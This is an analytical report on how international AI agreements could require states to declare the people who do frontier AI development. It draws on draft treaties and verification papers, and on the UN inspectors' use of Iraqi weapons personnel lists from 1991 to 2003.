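# Declaring personnel who work on frontier AI development under an international agreement

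## What a personnel declaration is and what it can show

A personnel declaration is a list of named people and their work that a state submits under an international agreement. Several states might, for example, agree to limit their largest AI projects. On the day the limits took effect, one state would send an encrypted file to the office the parties had set up to check compliance. The file would have 1,400 rows, each giving a person's name, employer, place of work and role, such as designing training methods or keeping a cluster of several thousand chips running. A month later, the state would send an update listing 31 people who had joined, 22 who had left and a few who had changed jobs.

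No AI agreement known to be in force requires personnel declarations, though some drafts written since 2023 would. There are precedents in other fields, and the closest is the lists of weapons personnel that UN inspectors obtained from Iraq between 1991 and 2003.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by running a learning algorithm over enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from a team led by the research organisation RAND, sets the threshold for large-scale work at thousands of AI chips running for several months. Training also takes staff, who choose the data, write and repair the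 code, notice when a training run is going wrong and decide what to try next. The paper counts the contributors whom developers named for three models of 2023 and 2024, with 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers defined "contributor" differently, and the counts probably leave out many people, such as those who build and maintain data centres. They still give the order of magnitude, which is hundreds of people per project, perhaps a thousand or two.

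An agreement could cap the number of computing operations that go into a model, require tests before release (for instance, of how far the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction), or ban some lines of research. A state that obeys any of these rules will fall behind a rival that secretly breaks them, so each party wants to know what the others are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether they can find out.

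Much of the work on checking compliance concerns hardware. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. However, one such scheme would need purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides trust. Methods that rely on people need far less preparation. Baker and colleagues say these methods are relatively simple and have ample precedent, but that nobody knows how reliable they would be for AI.

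### Correctness and completeness

In this report, a *covered project* is an AI development effort that falls under the agreement's rules, and a *covered person* is anyone the agreement requires a state to list. The *verification body* is the international or joint organisation that receives and checks declarations. A state's first full list of covered persons is its *baseline declaration*. The state later sends *change notices*, each reporting that a covered person has joined, left or changed role.

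A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, for example if each person listed works at the stated laboratory and on the stated project. It is *complete* if it includes everything that should be declared. A correct declaration can still leave out many of the people it should list.

Suppose the file of 1,400 names should have listed 1,500 people. The verification body draws 100 names at random, visits those people at work and finds every entry accurate. That is good evidence of correctness. If one entry in twenty were false, and a visit always exposed a false entry, a sample of 100 would include at least one false entry more than 99% of the time. Real visits are less reliable, since a visit may not reveal that someone spends three days a week on the declared project and two on something else. The visits provide no information about the 100 missing people, because the names are drawn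 only from the list. Visiting all 1,400 people on it would not help either.

An inspector can test an entry on the list by going to see the person, but finding someone who was omitted takes a lead from outside the list, such as information from a colleague, a payroll record or an unfamiliar author on a paper. The inspector then has to establish that this person does covered work and that the state had a duty to report it.

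Baker and colleagues divide the verification of computing in a similar way. One task is to confirm that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and the other is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. For the second task, inspectors must account for all the work in known data centres and rule out hidden ones. A personnel declaration can omit people in the same two ways. A state might leave an engineer off the roster of a declared laboratory, where a visitor may notice her among her listed colleagues. Or it might conceal an entire project, including its staff, in which case the verification body would not know where to look. Baker and colleagues point out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

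This asymmetry limits what a verification body could honestly report. It could state how many entries it had checked for correctness and how many errors it had found, but on completeness it could only describe how thoroughly it had searched for people missing from the declaration.

### What a list is for

Even an incomplete list is useful, most obviously for showing where skilled people now work. Baker and colleagues suggest "sanity checks" on what organisations claim to be doing, such as a major AI company's claim that it is spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Staff lists allow the same kind of check. If the declaration lists two hundred people with experience of training very large models as employees of a meteorological office, somebody should ask whether they are really working on weather forecasting.

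A list of names and roles also lets the verification body choose whom to interview. Without one, inspectors depend on the host government to produce people, and it will produce people it trusts. Inspectors can also use the list to find two people who should know the same facts and question them separately. Interviews work largely by revealing inconsistencies between accounts, since people who have agreed to lie may struggle to do it convincingly.

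A state or verification body that has the names of covered people can tell them what the agreement requires of them and whom to call if they see a violation, which they may not otherwise know. Baker and colleagues want employees to be able to confidentially review some of their employer's claims, and to meet verifiers regularly in person so that the employer cannot easily cut off a would-be whistleblower. Organising these meetings requires knowing who the employees are. An engineer who can read her own entry can also report that it is wrong, or that a colleague has none.

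The last use of a declaration is to commit the state to a version of the facts that other evidence can contradict. Suppose an intelligence service photographs a well-known AI researcher entering an unmarked building. With no declaration on file, this means little, because he could have many ordinary reasons to be there. If the state has declared that he teaches at a university 900 kilometres away, there is a *mismatch*, a difference between the declaration and another record that needs explaining, and the verification body has a specific question to put to the government. An agreement could also treat a false or missing entry as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could do this for a refusal to cooperate with checks, which would count as a procedural violation even if nobody proved that it concealed forbidden work.

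A hostile government that obtained a personnel declaration would know whom to recruit, bribe or threaten. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

Listing people is less intrusive than interviewing or watching them. The state compiles the list, and a person on it may never meet an inspector. An interview requires that person to answer questions, which is why Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope that the parties agree on beforehand. Watching means following people's movements or intercepting their messages, which intelligence agencies do without asking permission. A government might well accept a duty to list its researchers but refuse interviews and surveillance.

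Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A list of names, which is not one of the six, is better thought of as an aid to these three, since it cannot by itself catch anyone determined to hide. These layers depend on the difficulty of keeping a secret among a large group, and a violator can respond by using a small, carefully vetted group and keeping it under surveillance.

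Automation may shrink the group. In July 2026 more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain even then, including managers, data-centre builders and those who oversee the systems in use. But if a secret project needs 30 people instead of 500, there are fewer undeclared people for anyone to discover by chance, and each name missing from the declaration matters more.

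### Two kinds of agreement

What the list has to do depends on what the agreement does to the work. Some agreements would let large projects continue under monitoring. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, writing as president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks states for licensing regimes that make companies guarantee their systems are controllable and safe, both before development and before release. If states agreed to license projects in this way, the declaration would be a staff roster. The employer already holds most of the information in its personnel files. The work is legal, so the people doing it have no special reason to hide. Inspectors can compare the roster with the people they meet on site and with the size of the project, and a laboratory that declares 40 people for work that took its competitors 500 would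 have some explaining to do. (Automation might be the honest explanation.)

Other agreements would stop the work. Aguirre's statement also calls for a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors to themselves. After a halt, there would be no legal project to keep a roster for. The baseline declaration would record who did the work up to that day, and change notices would record their later moves to a bank, a chip designer or a university. These people would have broken no rule, but they would still know how to do the work, and a company or government could quietly bring them back together. The warning sign would be twenty members of one former training team joining the same small employer.

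A roster under licensing stays current because people go on it when the project hires them and come off when they leave. The baseline list of former staff under a halt leaves out anyone who learns the field later, so unless the agreement has a rule for adding them, the list will cover a smaller share of the capable people every year. Those on it may also have to keep reporting their jobs long after they have lost touch with the subject. A halt therefore places a greater burden on the people listed than licensing does, and its list is probably less complete.

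An agreement could license most training but prohibit some lines of work as *restricted research*, meaning research that the agreement bans or places under monitoring. This may be the hardest case for a personnel declaration, because an engineer declared on a licensed project may also be the person best able to do the banned work, at the same desk and with the same tools. The engineer's job title would not show which work they were doing.

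### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments are not close to an agreement of either kind. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "enable verification", in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but the declaration does not mention naming staff. The United States and China signed neither document. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its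 risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

So far, a duty to name the people who build frontier AI exists only in drafts, though the United States and China do talk about AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new dialogue with China in November, with a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Within the United States, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on safety measures in September. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to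 Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

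## What draft AI agreements since 2023 say about naming researchers

Drafts of AI agreements mostly imply a duty to name researchers. None of the proposals discussed here explicitly orders a state to submit a list of names, but each includes measures that nobody could carry out without one. Under the most demanding proposal, an international agency could track the employment and location of former AI researchers. The least demanding expresses doubt that anyone can track people at all.

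### The MIRI treaty drafts

The most demanding text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building such a system with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty's drafters call it illustrative, say they are not well-versed in international law, and describe many of their numbers as guesses.

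The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of every sizeable cluster of AI chips. It would also restrict research, including work on better methods for building frontier models, ways of spreading training across many small computers, AI paradigms other than machine learning, and improvements to AI chips. A Research Controls division within a new International Superintelligence Agency would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban.

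Article IX of the treaty would have each state create or empower a domestic agency to "maintain awareness of and relationships with" researchers and organisations working close to the restricted topics. The agency would tell them what is restricted and penalise anyone who broke the restrictions. The Research Controls division would develop ways to check compliance with the bans. The article suggests placing auditors in high-risk organisations, interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, and monitoring their "employment status and whereabouts".

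An engineer who trained language models until the halt and now teaches school chemistry would therefore be a covered person. A university researcher who works on small image-recognition models might also be covered, depending on what counts as "adjacent", which the article leaves open. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's Director-General could immediately change the limits of restricted research, and the change would stand for thirty days before the agency's Executive Council had to approve it. Such a change might add several hundred covered people, and someone would have to identify them.

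The division's methods "could include" monitoring, and states must assist with whatever methods it adopts, but the treaty does not require the division to track anyone's movements. Article IX does not mention a list of former researchers either, though monitoring their jobs would in practice require one. The domestic agency seems the natural body to keep it. The treaty leaves open whether the agency would send the names to the division or the division would compile its own list.

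The same treaty is much more exact about chips. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each state would submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If the drafters had treated people the same way, there would be a baseline declaration after four months and a fresh list every quarter. (The advance notice would be harder to manage, since engineers do not usually consult their government before resigning.)

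The penalties show a similar difference in priority. Article XII would allow sabotage or even military action, as a last resort, against a state working towards superintelligence in breach of the articles on training, chips or restricted research. Breaches of Article IX are not on the list that would justify such action. A state that obstructed the monitoring of its researchers would still be in breach, and the Executive Council could call for sanctions.

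In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of Article IX but drops the word "whereabouts", so that the monitoring covers only employment status. If a former training engineer took a job with an insurance company, her employment status would show only that job, while her whereabouts might show that she spends four days a week in a town with a large data centre and no insurance office. The shorter wording gives her more privacy, but the monitoring would miss a sham job.

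The revised draft also replaces the international agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and the Research Controls division would coordinate the interviews. A researcher's home state could oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect a Chinese engineer from American interviewers who tried to bully or recruit her, but her own government would also hear everything she said, so she would be unlikely to report a secret government project.

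Articles IX and X of the draft are in tension. Under Article IX, reports on researchers should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, to protect individuals as well as states. Article X requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives, including declarations and registers, unfiltered to the US and Chinese governments. If American companies gave that body their staff lists, the Chinese government would get them in full. The two governments receiving the lists are also the ones with the most reason to recruit from them. Scher and colleagues include the Article X rule because they expect both powers to insist on verification based on their own analysis, which is plausible.

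They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough that states might be able to monitor "a significant fraction" of the best researchers. They concede that a project needing only a few people and ordinary hardware could escape notice. They suggest that in the much larger semiconductor industry, monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals.

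Scher and colleagues' precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with colleagues abroad. The comparison is only partly apt, because scientists who could get work through the centre had a reason to identify themselves to it, whereas Article IX sets penalties for researchers but offers them no pay. Scher and colleagues say that incentives could complement the penalties, and they cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well.

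### Researchers who declare themselves

The clearest call for people to be declared is in a later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with research bans. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared high-risk organisations, five for checking what declared chips are used for, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Declaration is an assumption behind the twelve monitoring mechanisms rather than one of the 28. According to Scher, an agreement would probably require high-risk organisations and individuals to "declare themselves to the verification authorities" and accept monitoring.

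People and organizations are "high-risk" here if they are relatively likely to do restricted research that matters, either because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify.

Under this arrangement, the organisation or the researcher makes the declaration, not the state. This makes some sense because a researcher knows her own career better than a ministry does, but she would have little reason to come forward. Once declared, she might have to run monitoring software on her work computer, register her research plans in advance, submit her results for review before publication, and perhaps work in a secure room without her phone. If she kept quiet, she would avoid all of this unless somebody found her. Scher does not say what the penalty for failing to declare would be.

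Self-declaration is best suited to well-known AI companies, which Scher considers generally law-abiding. It would do little about his other two kinds of violator, secret government projects and rogue academics. He relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find covert projects. The agencies would begin by identifying people and organisations likely to do restricted research, in effect compiling their own list without relying on declarations.

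Scher also guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, most people on a list of declared researchers would already have stopped this work. The list could still help investigators by narrowing their search.

Under one of the 28 mechanisms, high-risk organisations would periodically submit statements, signed by perhaps five or more named employees from different divisions, that no restricted research was under way or planned. The mechanism is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. Scher thinks the statements would be cheap to collect but would not stop a highly competent adversary.

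### Reports that assume a list without asking for one

Neither of the two long verification reports from July 2025 proposes a staff list as a separate measure, but Baker and colleagues come close to assuming one in an appendix on protecting whistleblowers from a hostile government.

Baker and colleagues propose holding regular meetings between employees and verifiers in a building the verifier controls, perhaps close to the employees' own office, because a state could watch its engineers' homes and tamper with their computers. The state under inspection would periodically send "various relevant employees" there. All the visits could last equally long, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of her visit.

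This works only if the state sends the right people, and Baker and colleagues recognise that it might lie about who they are. The verifier could look the visitors up in publications and on social media, or test whether they know what somebody in their role should know. It could also compare the number of employees the state claims for a role with the number the role normally needs. This last check requires the state to have said how many people hold each role, so the scheme assumes something like a staff list, although Baker and colleagues specify neither its contents nor a deadline for it. They add that if the group included impostors or left people out, its members could report the deception.

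A list of researchers would leave out many useful witnesses. Baker and colleagues note that construction crews, procurement staff and chip suppliers might all know about a hidden data centre. Sending everyone on visits would be impractical, since a supplier such as the chipmaker TSMC has about 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit the visits mainly to the most relevant people, and somebody would have to choose them.

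Harack and colleagues are more sceptical. They describe an agreement under which the verifier has the right to interview anyone in "a designated group", and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency can already interview declared nuclear personnel. Interviewing a designated group requires a list of its members, but they do not say who would write the list or how. They also discuss controls through which a state would show that it manages its staff as agreed and that "no additional personnel are present". Showing that nobody else is present again raises the problem of completeness.

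For this reason they call monitoring relevant people "likely infeasible" and would rather focus on hardware, which is far easier to account for completely. They consider having AI systems watch key personnel continuously, but the state would still need to prove that no one else could break the agreement. The monitoring system would also be an extremely valuable target for spies.

This is compatible with MIRI's view that tracking researchers may be feasible. Scher and colleagues think states could follow a significant fraction of the top researchers, while Harack and colleagues doubt that a state could ever prove it had accounted for everyone. (Scher is a co-author of both reports, though Harack and colleagues state that no author necessarily agrees with every claim in theirs.) Tracking most of the experienced staff from the leading laboratories would be a serious obstacle for a secret project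 that needed them, but a much smaller one for a project that could train newcomers or leave the research to AI systems.

Opinions differ more sharply on whether staff would disclose what they know. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower systems can help in settings such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

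*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of five security agreements, describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no formal inspections and relied on states to report on themselves. This one case gives the optimists some support because it shows that people inside a secret military project sometimes talk, but it doesn't show how often they keep quiet.

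### The danger of repression

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their agreement, including "tracking researchers", are open to authoritarian misuse. They respond mainly that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement they expect a private company to build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control by several states, narrowly defined powers, and transparency.

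The comparison will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Even for them, it does not address the danger to a researcher from her own government. Under Article IX, that government's agency would know who she was and what she worked on, would have the power to punish her, and might oversee her interview with foreign inspectors. Shared international control would not limit the government's power over her. Article X would do more for her, because it bans retaliation against whistleblowers and promises asylum to them and their families, but most people on a list would have no violations to report.

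Scher repeats the warning in 2026, naming "political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach, and security leakage" as possible results of inadequate safeguards. He considers whistleblower programmes low-risk but says some other mechanisms would need extremely careful implementation. He leaves the detailed safeguards to future work. His catalogue includes research into better lie detection, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because of its potential for abuse.

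### The provisions compared

| Proposal | Who declares | Who is covered | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (treaty) | Not stated; a domestic agency must know the researchers | People formerly in restricted research or now in adjacent areas | Not stated | Research Controls division of the international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Not stated; a domestic agency must know the researchers | The same groups, with a narrower definition of restricted research | Not stated | The United States and China, with the Research Controls division |
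| Scher | High-risk organisations and individuals | Themselves | Not stated for declarations; "periodically" for signed staff statements | Verification authorities |
| Baker and colleagues | Implied: the state that sends the employees | "Relevant employees" | Periodic visits, no interval given | The verifier, which may be a rival state or a third party |
| Harack and colleagues | Not stated | "A designated group" | Not stated | The verifier |

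None of the five proposals in the table sets a deadline for a first list of people or specifies, in days or months, how often it must be updated. Only Scher explicitly says who would make the declaration, and he assigns it to the organisations and researchers themselves. None of the five sets out a duty for the state itself to submit names.

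## Iraq's lists of weapons personnel, 1991 to 2003

In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors an explicit right to a list of the people who had worked on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. None of these AI drafts gives inspectors such a right. Iraq's first list was badly incomplete, which the inspectors could show because their predecessors had spent much of the 1990s collecting names. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 expecting to find the weapons that Iraq had failed to account for, but they did not find them.

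Iraq accepted inspections after losing the 1991 Gulf War, and later under the threat of another war, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would presumably have chosen to join. The case is therefore a poor guide to how cooperative those parties would be, but it is more useful for showing what inspectors can do with a list of names and how they can tell when names are missing.

### The car park in Baghdad

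The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in a nuclear weapon. It admitted to enriching uranium only in July, after inspectors had photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment out of a military camp (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Thorne led one of the inspections.

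A sixth nuclear team arrived on 22 September under David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff. Early the next morning it entered a building in Baghdad and found a large quantity of papers on Iraq's nuclear activities. Iraqi officials blocked the exit and refused to let the team remove the papers, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991). The officials then confiscated some of the papers. When the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, Iraq held the whole team for four days in the car park of the headquarters of its nuclear weapons programme, known as Petrochemical 3. It released them with the documents after the Security Council's president threatened enforcement action, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

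While the team sat there, Iraq maintained that the papers were mainly personnel records and did not prove that it had a weapons programme, according to a CBS radio broadcast summarised in Past Daily's *55 Hours In Baghdad And A Word From Kimberly Bergalis*. The papers did include staff records. Thorne mentions organisation charts and payrolls, as well as a progress report on the weapon itself. But the payrolls and charts were also evidence of the weapons programme, because together they showed that it was large, well organised and well funded. The number of staff on a payroll is a fair measure of how serious a project is.

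Iraq had objected to the collection of staff records from the start. In *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1991), it complained to the Security Council that the inspectors were photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. A week later, the foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, protested in *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991) that Kay had insisted on information about employees' private and family lives, and on the names of those who had written scientific and management reports. Hussein called this a violation of human rights, and said its purpose was to terrorise the staff and their families and put their lives in danger.

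He also objected to where the information was going, citing a statement by Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, that Kay had given Washington important information about the documents before it reached the UN. Iraq's ambassador to the IAEA repeated both complaints in the IAEA's *Letter of 5 December 1991 to the Director General* (1992), after the agency gave Kay an award. The director general, Hans Blix, replied that Kay deserved the award but did not respond to the point about the files.

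Kay mentioned the stand-off only in passing in *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000). He confirmed that intelligence agencies had debriefed him after missions, at a facility the Americans and British had set up in Bahrain. He said he went there on Ekeus's instructions and thought the arrangement sensible, because agencies that learned what inspectors had found would give them better leads next time.

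Iraq was hiding a bomb programme when it made these complaints, and some of them were petty, such as one about an inspector who had undressed to wash. The complaint about names is harder to dismiss. An engineer worried about his family's safety would object to inspectors copying staff files, but so would a government hiding a programme, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell which motive is behind the objection. Information from the inspectors' files, if not the files themselves, did spread beyond the UN.

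### Names in the declarations of the 1990s

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete" disclosures of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. Iraq submitted many documents under that title over the next seven years. They were mainly accounts of what it had made, used and destroyed, but they also named people who had taken part. The later UN reports that mention these names do not give a total. Iraq also had to file a declaration every six months on the sites that inspectors monitored, including details of the sites' staff.

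Much of what Iraq declared was wrong or incomplete. Until July 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. A month later Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from Kamal's chicken farm, and issued new declarations in 1996 and 1997.

Inspectors asked the Iraqis what they had bought from foreign companies. According to Kay, the Iraqis denied having bought anything unless they thought the inspectors had information, in which case they admitted only to the purchases they thought the inspectors knew about.

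UNSCOM could not rely on such declarations, so it gathered its own information from interviews, captured documents, suppliers and intelligence. By the time its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, it knew the names of more than 3,500 people associated with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inherited the archive a year later. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, and the new commission's staff spent part of that time going through the files.

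### Resolution 1441 and the request for names

The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. Paragraph 7 gave inspectors the right to the names of "all personnel currently and formerly associated" with the four weapons programmes and the related research, development and production facilities, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002).

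That wording has no starting date and no minimum level of responsibility, so read literally it would include a cleaner who had worked at a chemical weapons plant in 1984. Iraq had 30 days to submit its main weapons declaration, but it owed the names only when inspectors asked for them, and the resolution set no deadline for an answer. Under paragraph 4, omissions from Iraq's declarations and a failure to cooperate would constitute a further "material breach". The resolution also warned of serious consequences, so in theory a missing name could have contributed to a case for war.

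Blix, who then headed UNMOVIC, had to turn this clause into a request that Iraq could answer. He told Iraqi officials in November to expect it. Iraq filed its main declaration, some 12,000 pages long, on 7 December. It left the names out of several chapters, stating that it expected to receive the request (Blix, 2002, *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*). Blix sent the request on 12 December in a letter to General Amir Al-Saadi, asking for the names before the end of the year. That gave Iraq 19 days to list the staff of its programmes, including a chemical programme that dated back to the late 1960s.

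Blix suggested that Iraq work down a pyramid, starting with the leaders of each programme and continuing through managers, scientists, engineers and technicians, but leaving out the basic layer of workers. This was a sensible way to narrow the clause, because it cut the number of names and meant that the most important people would already be on the list if Iraq ran out of time. Its weakness was that it left the Iraqi government to decide where technicians ended and workers began.

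Blix wanted the list mainly to see where people from the old biological weapons programme were now working and to help inspectors choose whom to interview. Iraq often said that it had destroyed the relevant documents. Blix argued in January that, if so, it should at least produce people who could describe what they had done. He added that it would be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs.

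### 400 names against 3,500

The list arrived on 28 December, three days early. It contained more than 500 names in the chemical, biological, nuclear and missile fields, according to a joint press statement by the IAEA and UNMOVIC (IAEA, 2002). A month later, Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council that Iraq had provided some 400 names. The two figures are consistent because Blix counted only the chemical, biological and missile staff, for whom UNMOVIC was responsible. The nuclear staff, who came under the IAEA, must have made up roughly the other hundred.

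Blix compared the 400 names Iraq had supplied with the 3,500 people UNSCOM had interviewed or had learned of from documents and other sources. Iraq had named about 11% as many people as the inspectors already knew of. After Blix complained in Baghdad in January, Iraq added some 80 names, which raised the figure to just under 14%.

These percentages don't measure how complete Iraq's list was, because Blix did not say how many of the 400 were among the 3,500. Some may have been new to the inspectors. UNSCOM's names could also have included basic workers, whom Blix's request excluded. If half of the 3,500 fell outside the request, the 400 names would come to 23% of the rest, which is still poor but twice as high as 11%. Nobody outside UNMOVIC could tell which figure was more accurate.

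A second test avoided the problem by comparing the names in two of Iraq's own documents. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) called the December list inadequate because it left out some of the people Iraq had named in its earlier "full, final and complete" declaration. Iraq could not reply that UNSCOM had relied on a bad informant or confused two people, since Iraq itself had said these people took part. It might have argued that some of them were basic workers, but the report does not mention this defence.

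This test was more convincing but also more limited. It could reveal only omissions of people whom Iraq had previously acknowledged, and UNMOVIC did not publish how many such omissions it found. To identify anyone Iraq had concealed from the beginning, the inspectors needed names from other sources, such as the 3,500.

Both tests depended on an archive that took more than seven years of inspections to build. By 2003 the database held about a million entries of all kinds. If Iraq had sent the same list to a new agency with no records, 500 names in 16 days might have looked like a respectable effort. A verification body for AI would start much closer to that position. It could collect names from published papers, and perhaps estimate statistically how many were missing, but it would have no earlier declarations to check the first one against.

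### Further lists, up to the invasion

By the end of February, Iraq had added more names to its list for the missile programme and said it was ready to do the same in the other fields. That month it also sent lists of people who had taken part in destroying weapons in the summer of 1991.

The names of the people who had destroyed Iraq's weapons were potentially the most valuable of all. Iraq said that in the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal, without UN supervision, along with most of the paperwork. For example, it claimed to have disposed of about 8,500 litres of anthrax this way, but gave no convincing evidence. If the documents were gone, the best remaining evidence was the memory of the people who had done the work. UNMOVIC planned to start interviewing them soon, but warned that the interviews would help only if they were credible.

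UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) reports that Iraq had listed fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's databases had more than 325 people who had done chemical weapons research or held responsible positions in production at a single site, the Muthanna State Establishment. This comparison is much fairer than 400 against 3,500. The 325 were researchers and people in responsible posts, so Iraq could not have left them out as basic workers, and they came from only one part of the programme that Iraq's list was supposed to cover.

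UNMOVIC also noted that most of the lists explicitly stopped at 1991. This fitted Iraq's claim that its banned programmes had ended then, but the inspectors were trying to find out whether that claim was true. They were particularly worried about the four years from the end of 1998, when they had been out of the country, and a list that ended in 1991 could not include anyone recruited in that time. UNMOVIC therefore asked for the employment records since 1998 of everyone associated with the old programmes, which would at least show what the known experts had been doing.

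There was one exception to the 1991 cut-off. Iraq supplied 685 names for its current missile programmes, more than it had given in December for all four weapons fields together. It was allowed to build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so these people worked openly on projects that Iraq had declared, and the government would have had up-to-date staff records for them. The difference is much like the one between a staff roster under licensing and a register of former researchers after a halt. (Open work was not always permitted work. In February UNMOVIC ruled that one of the declared missiles, the Al Samoud 2, could fly too far and that Iraq must destroy it.)

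On 14 March Iraq handed over 183 more names from the old chemical weapons programme, according to an IAEA press statement the next day (IAEA 2003). This brought the total to fewer than 315, still below UNMOVIC's count for Muthanna alone. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March.

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) reports that Iraq provided 31 lists of scientists in all, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed banned materials. UNMOVIC's working document had recorded four occasions on which Iraq submitted names. The two counts could both be right if Iraq sent several lists at a time and sent more after 6 March.

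The inspectors got little use out of these names. By late January they had asked 11 people for private interviews, and all 11 had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. Between January and March the inspectors requested 54 private interviews and got 14. Some people on the destruction lists had helped destroy the anthrax, but the inspectors had to leave before they could talk to them.

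### What the invasion did and did not find

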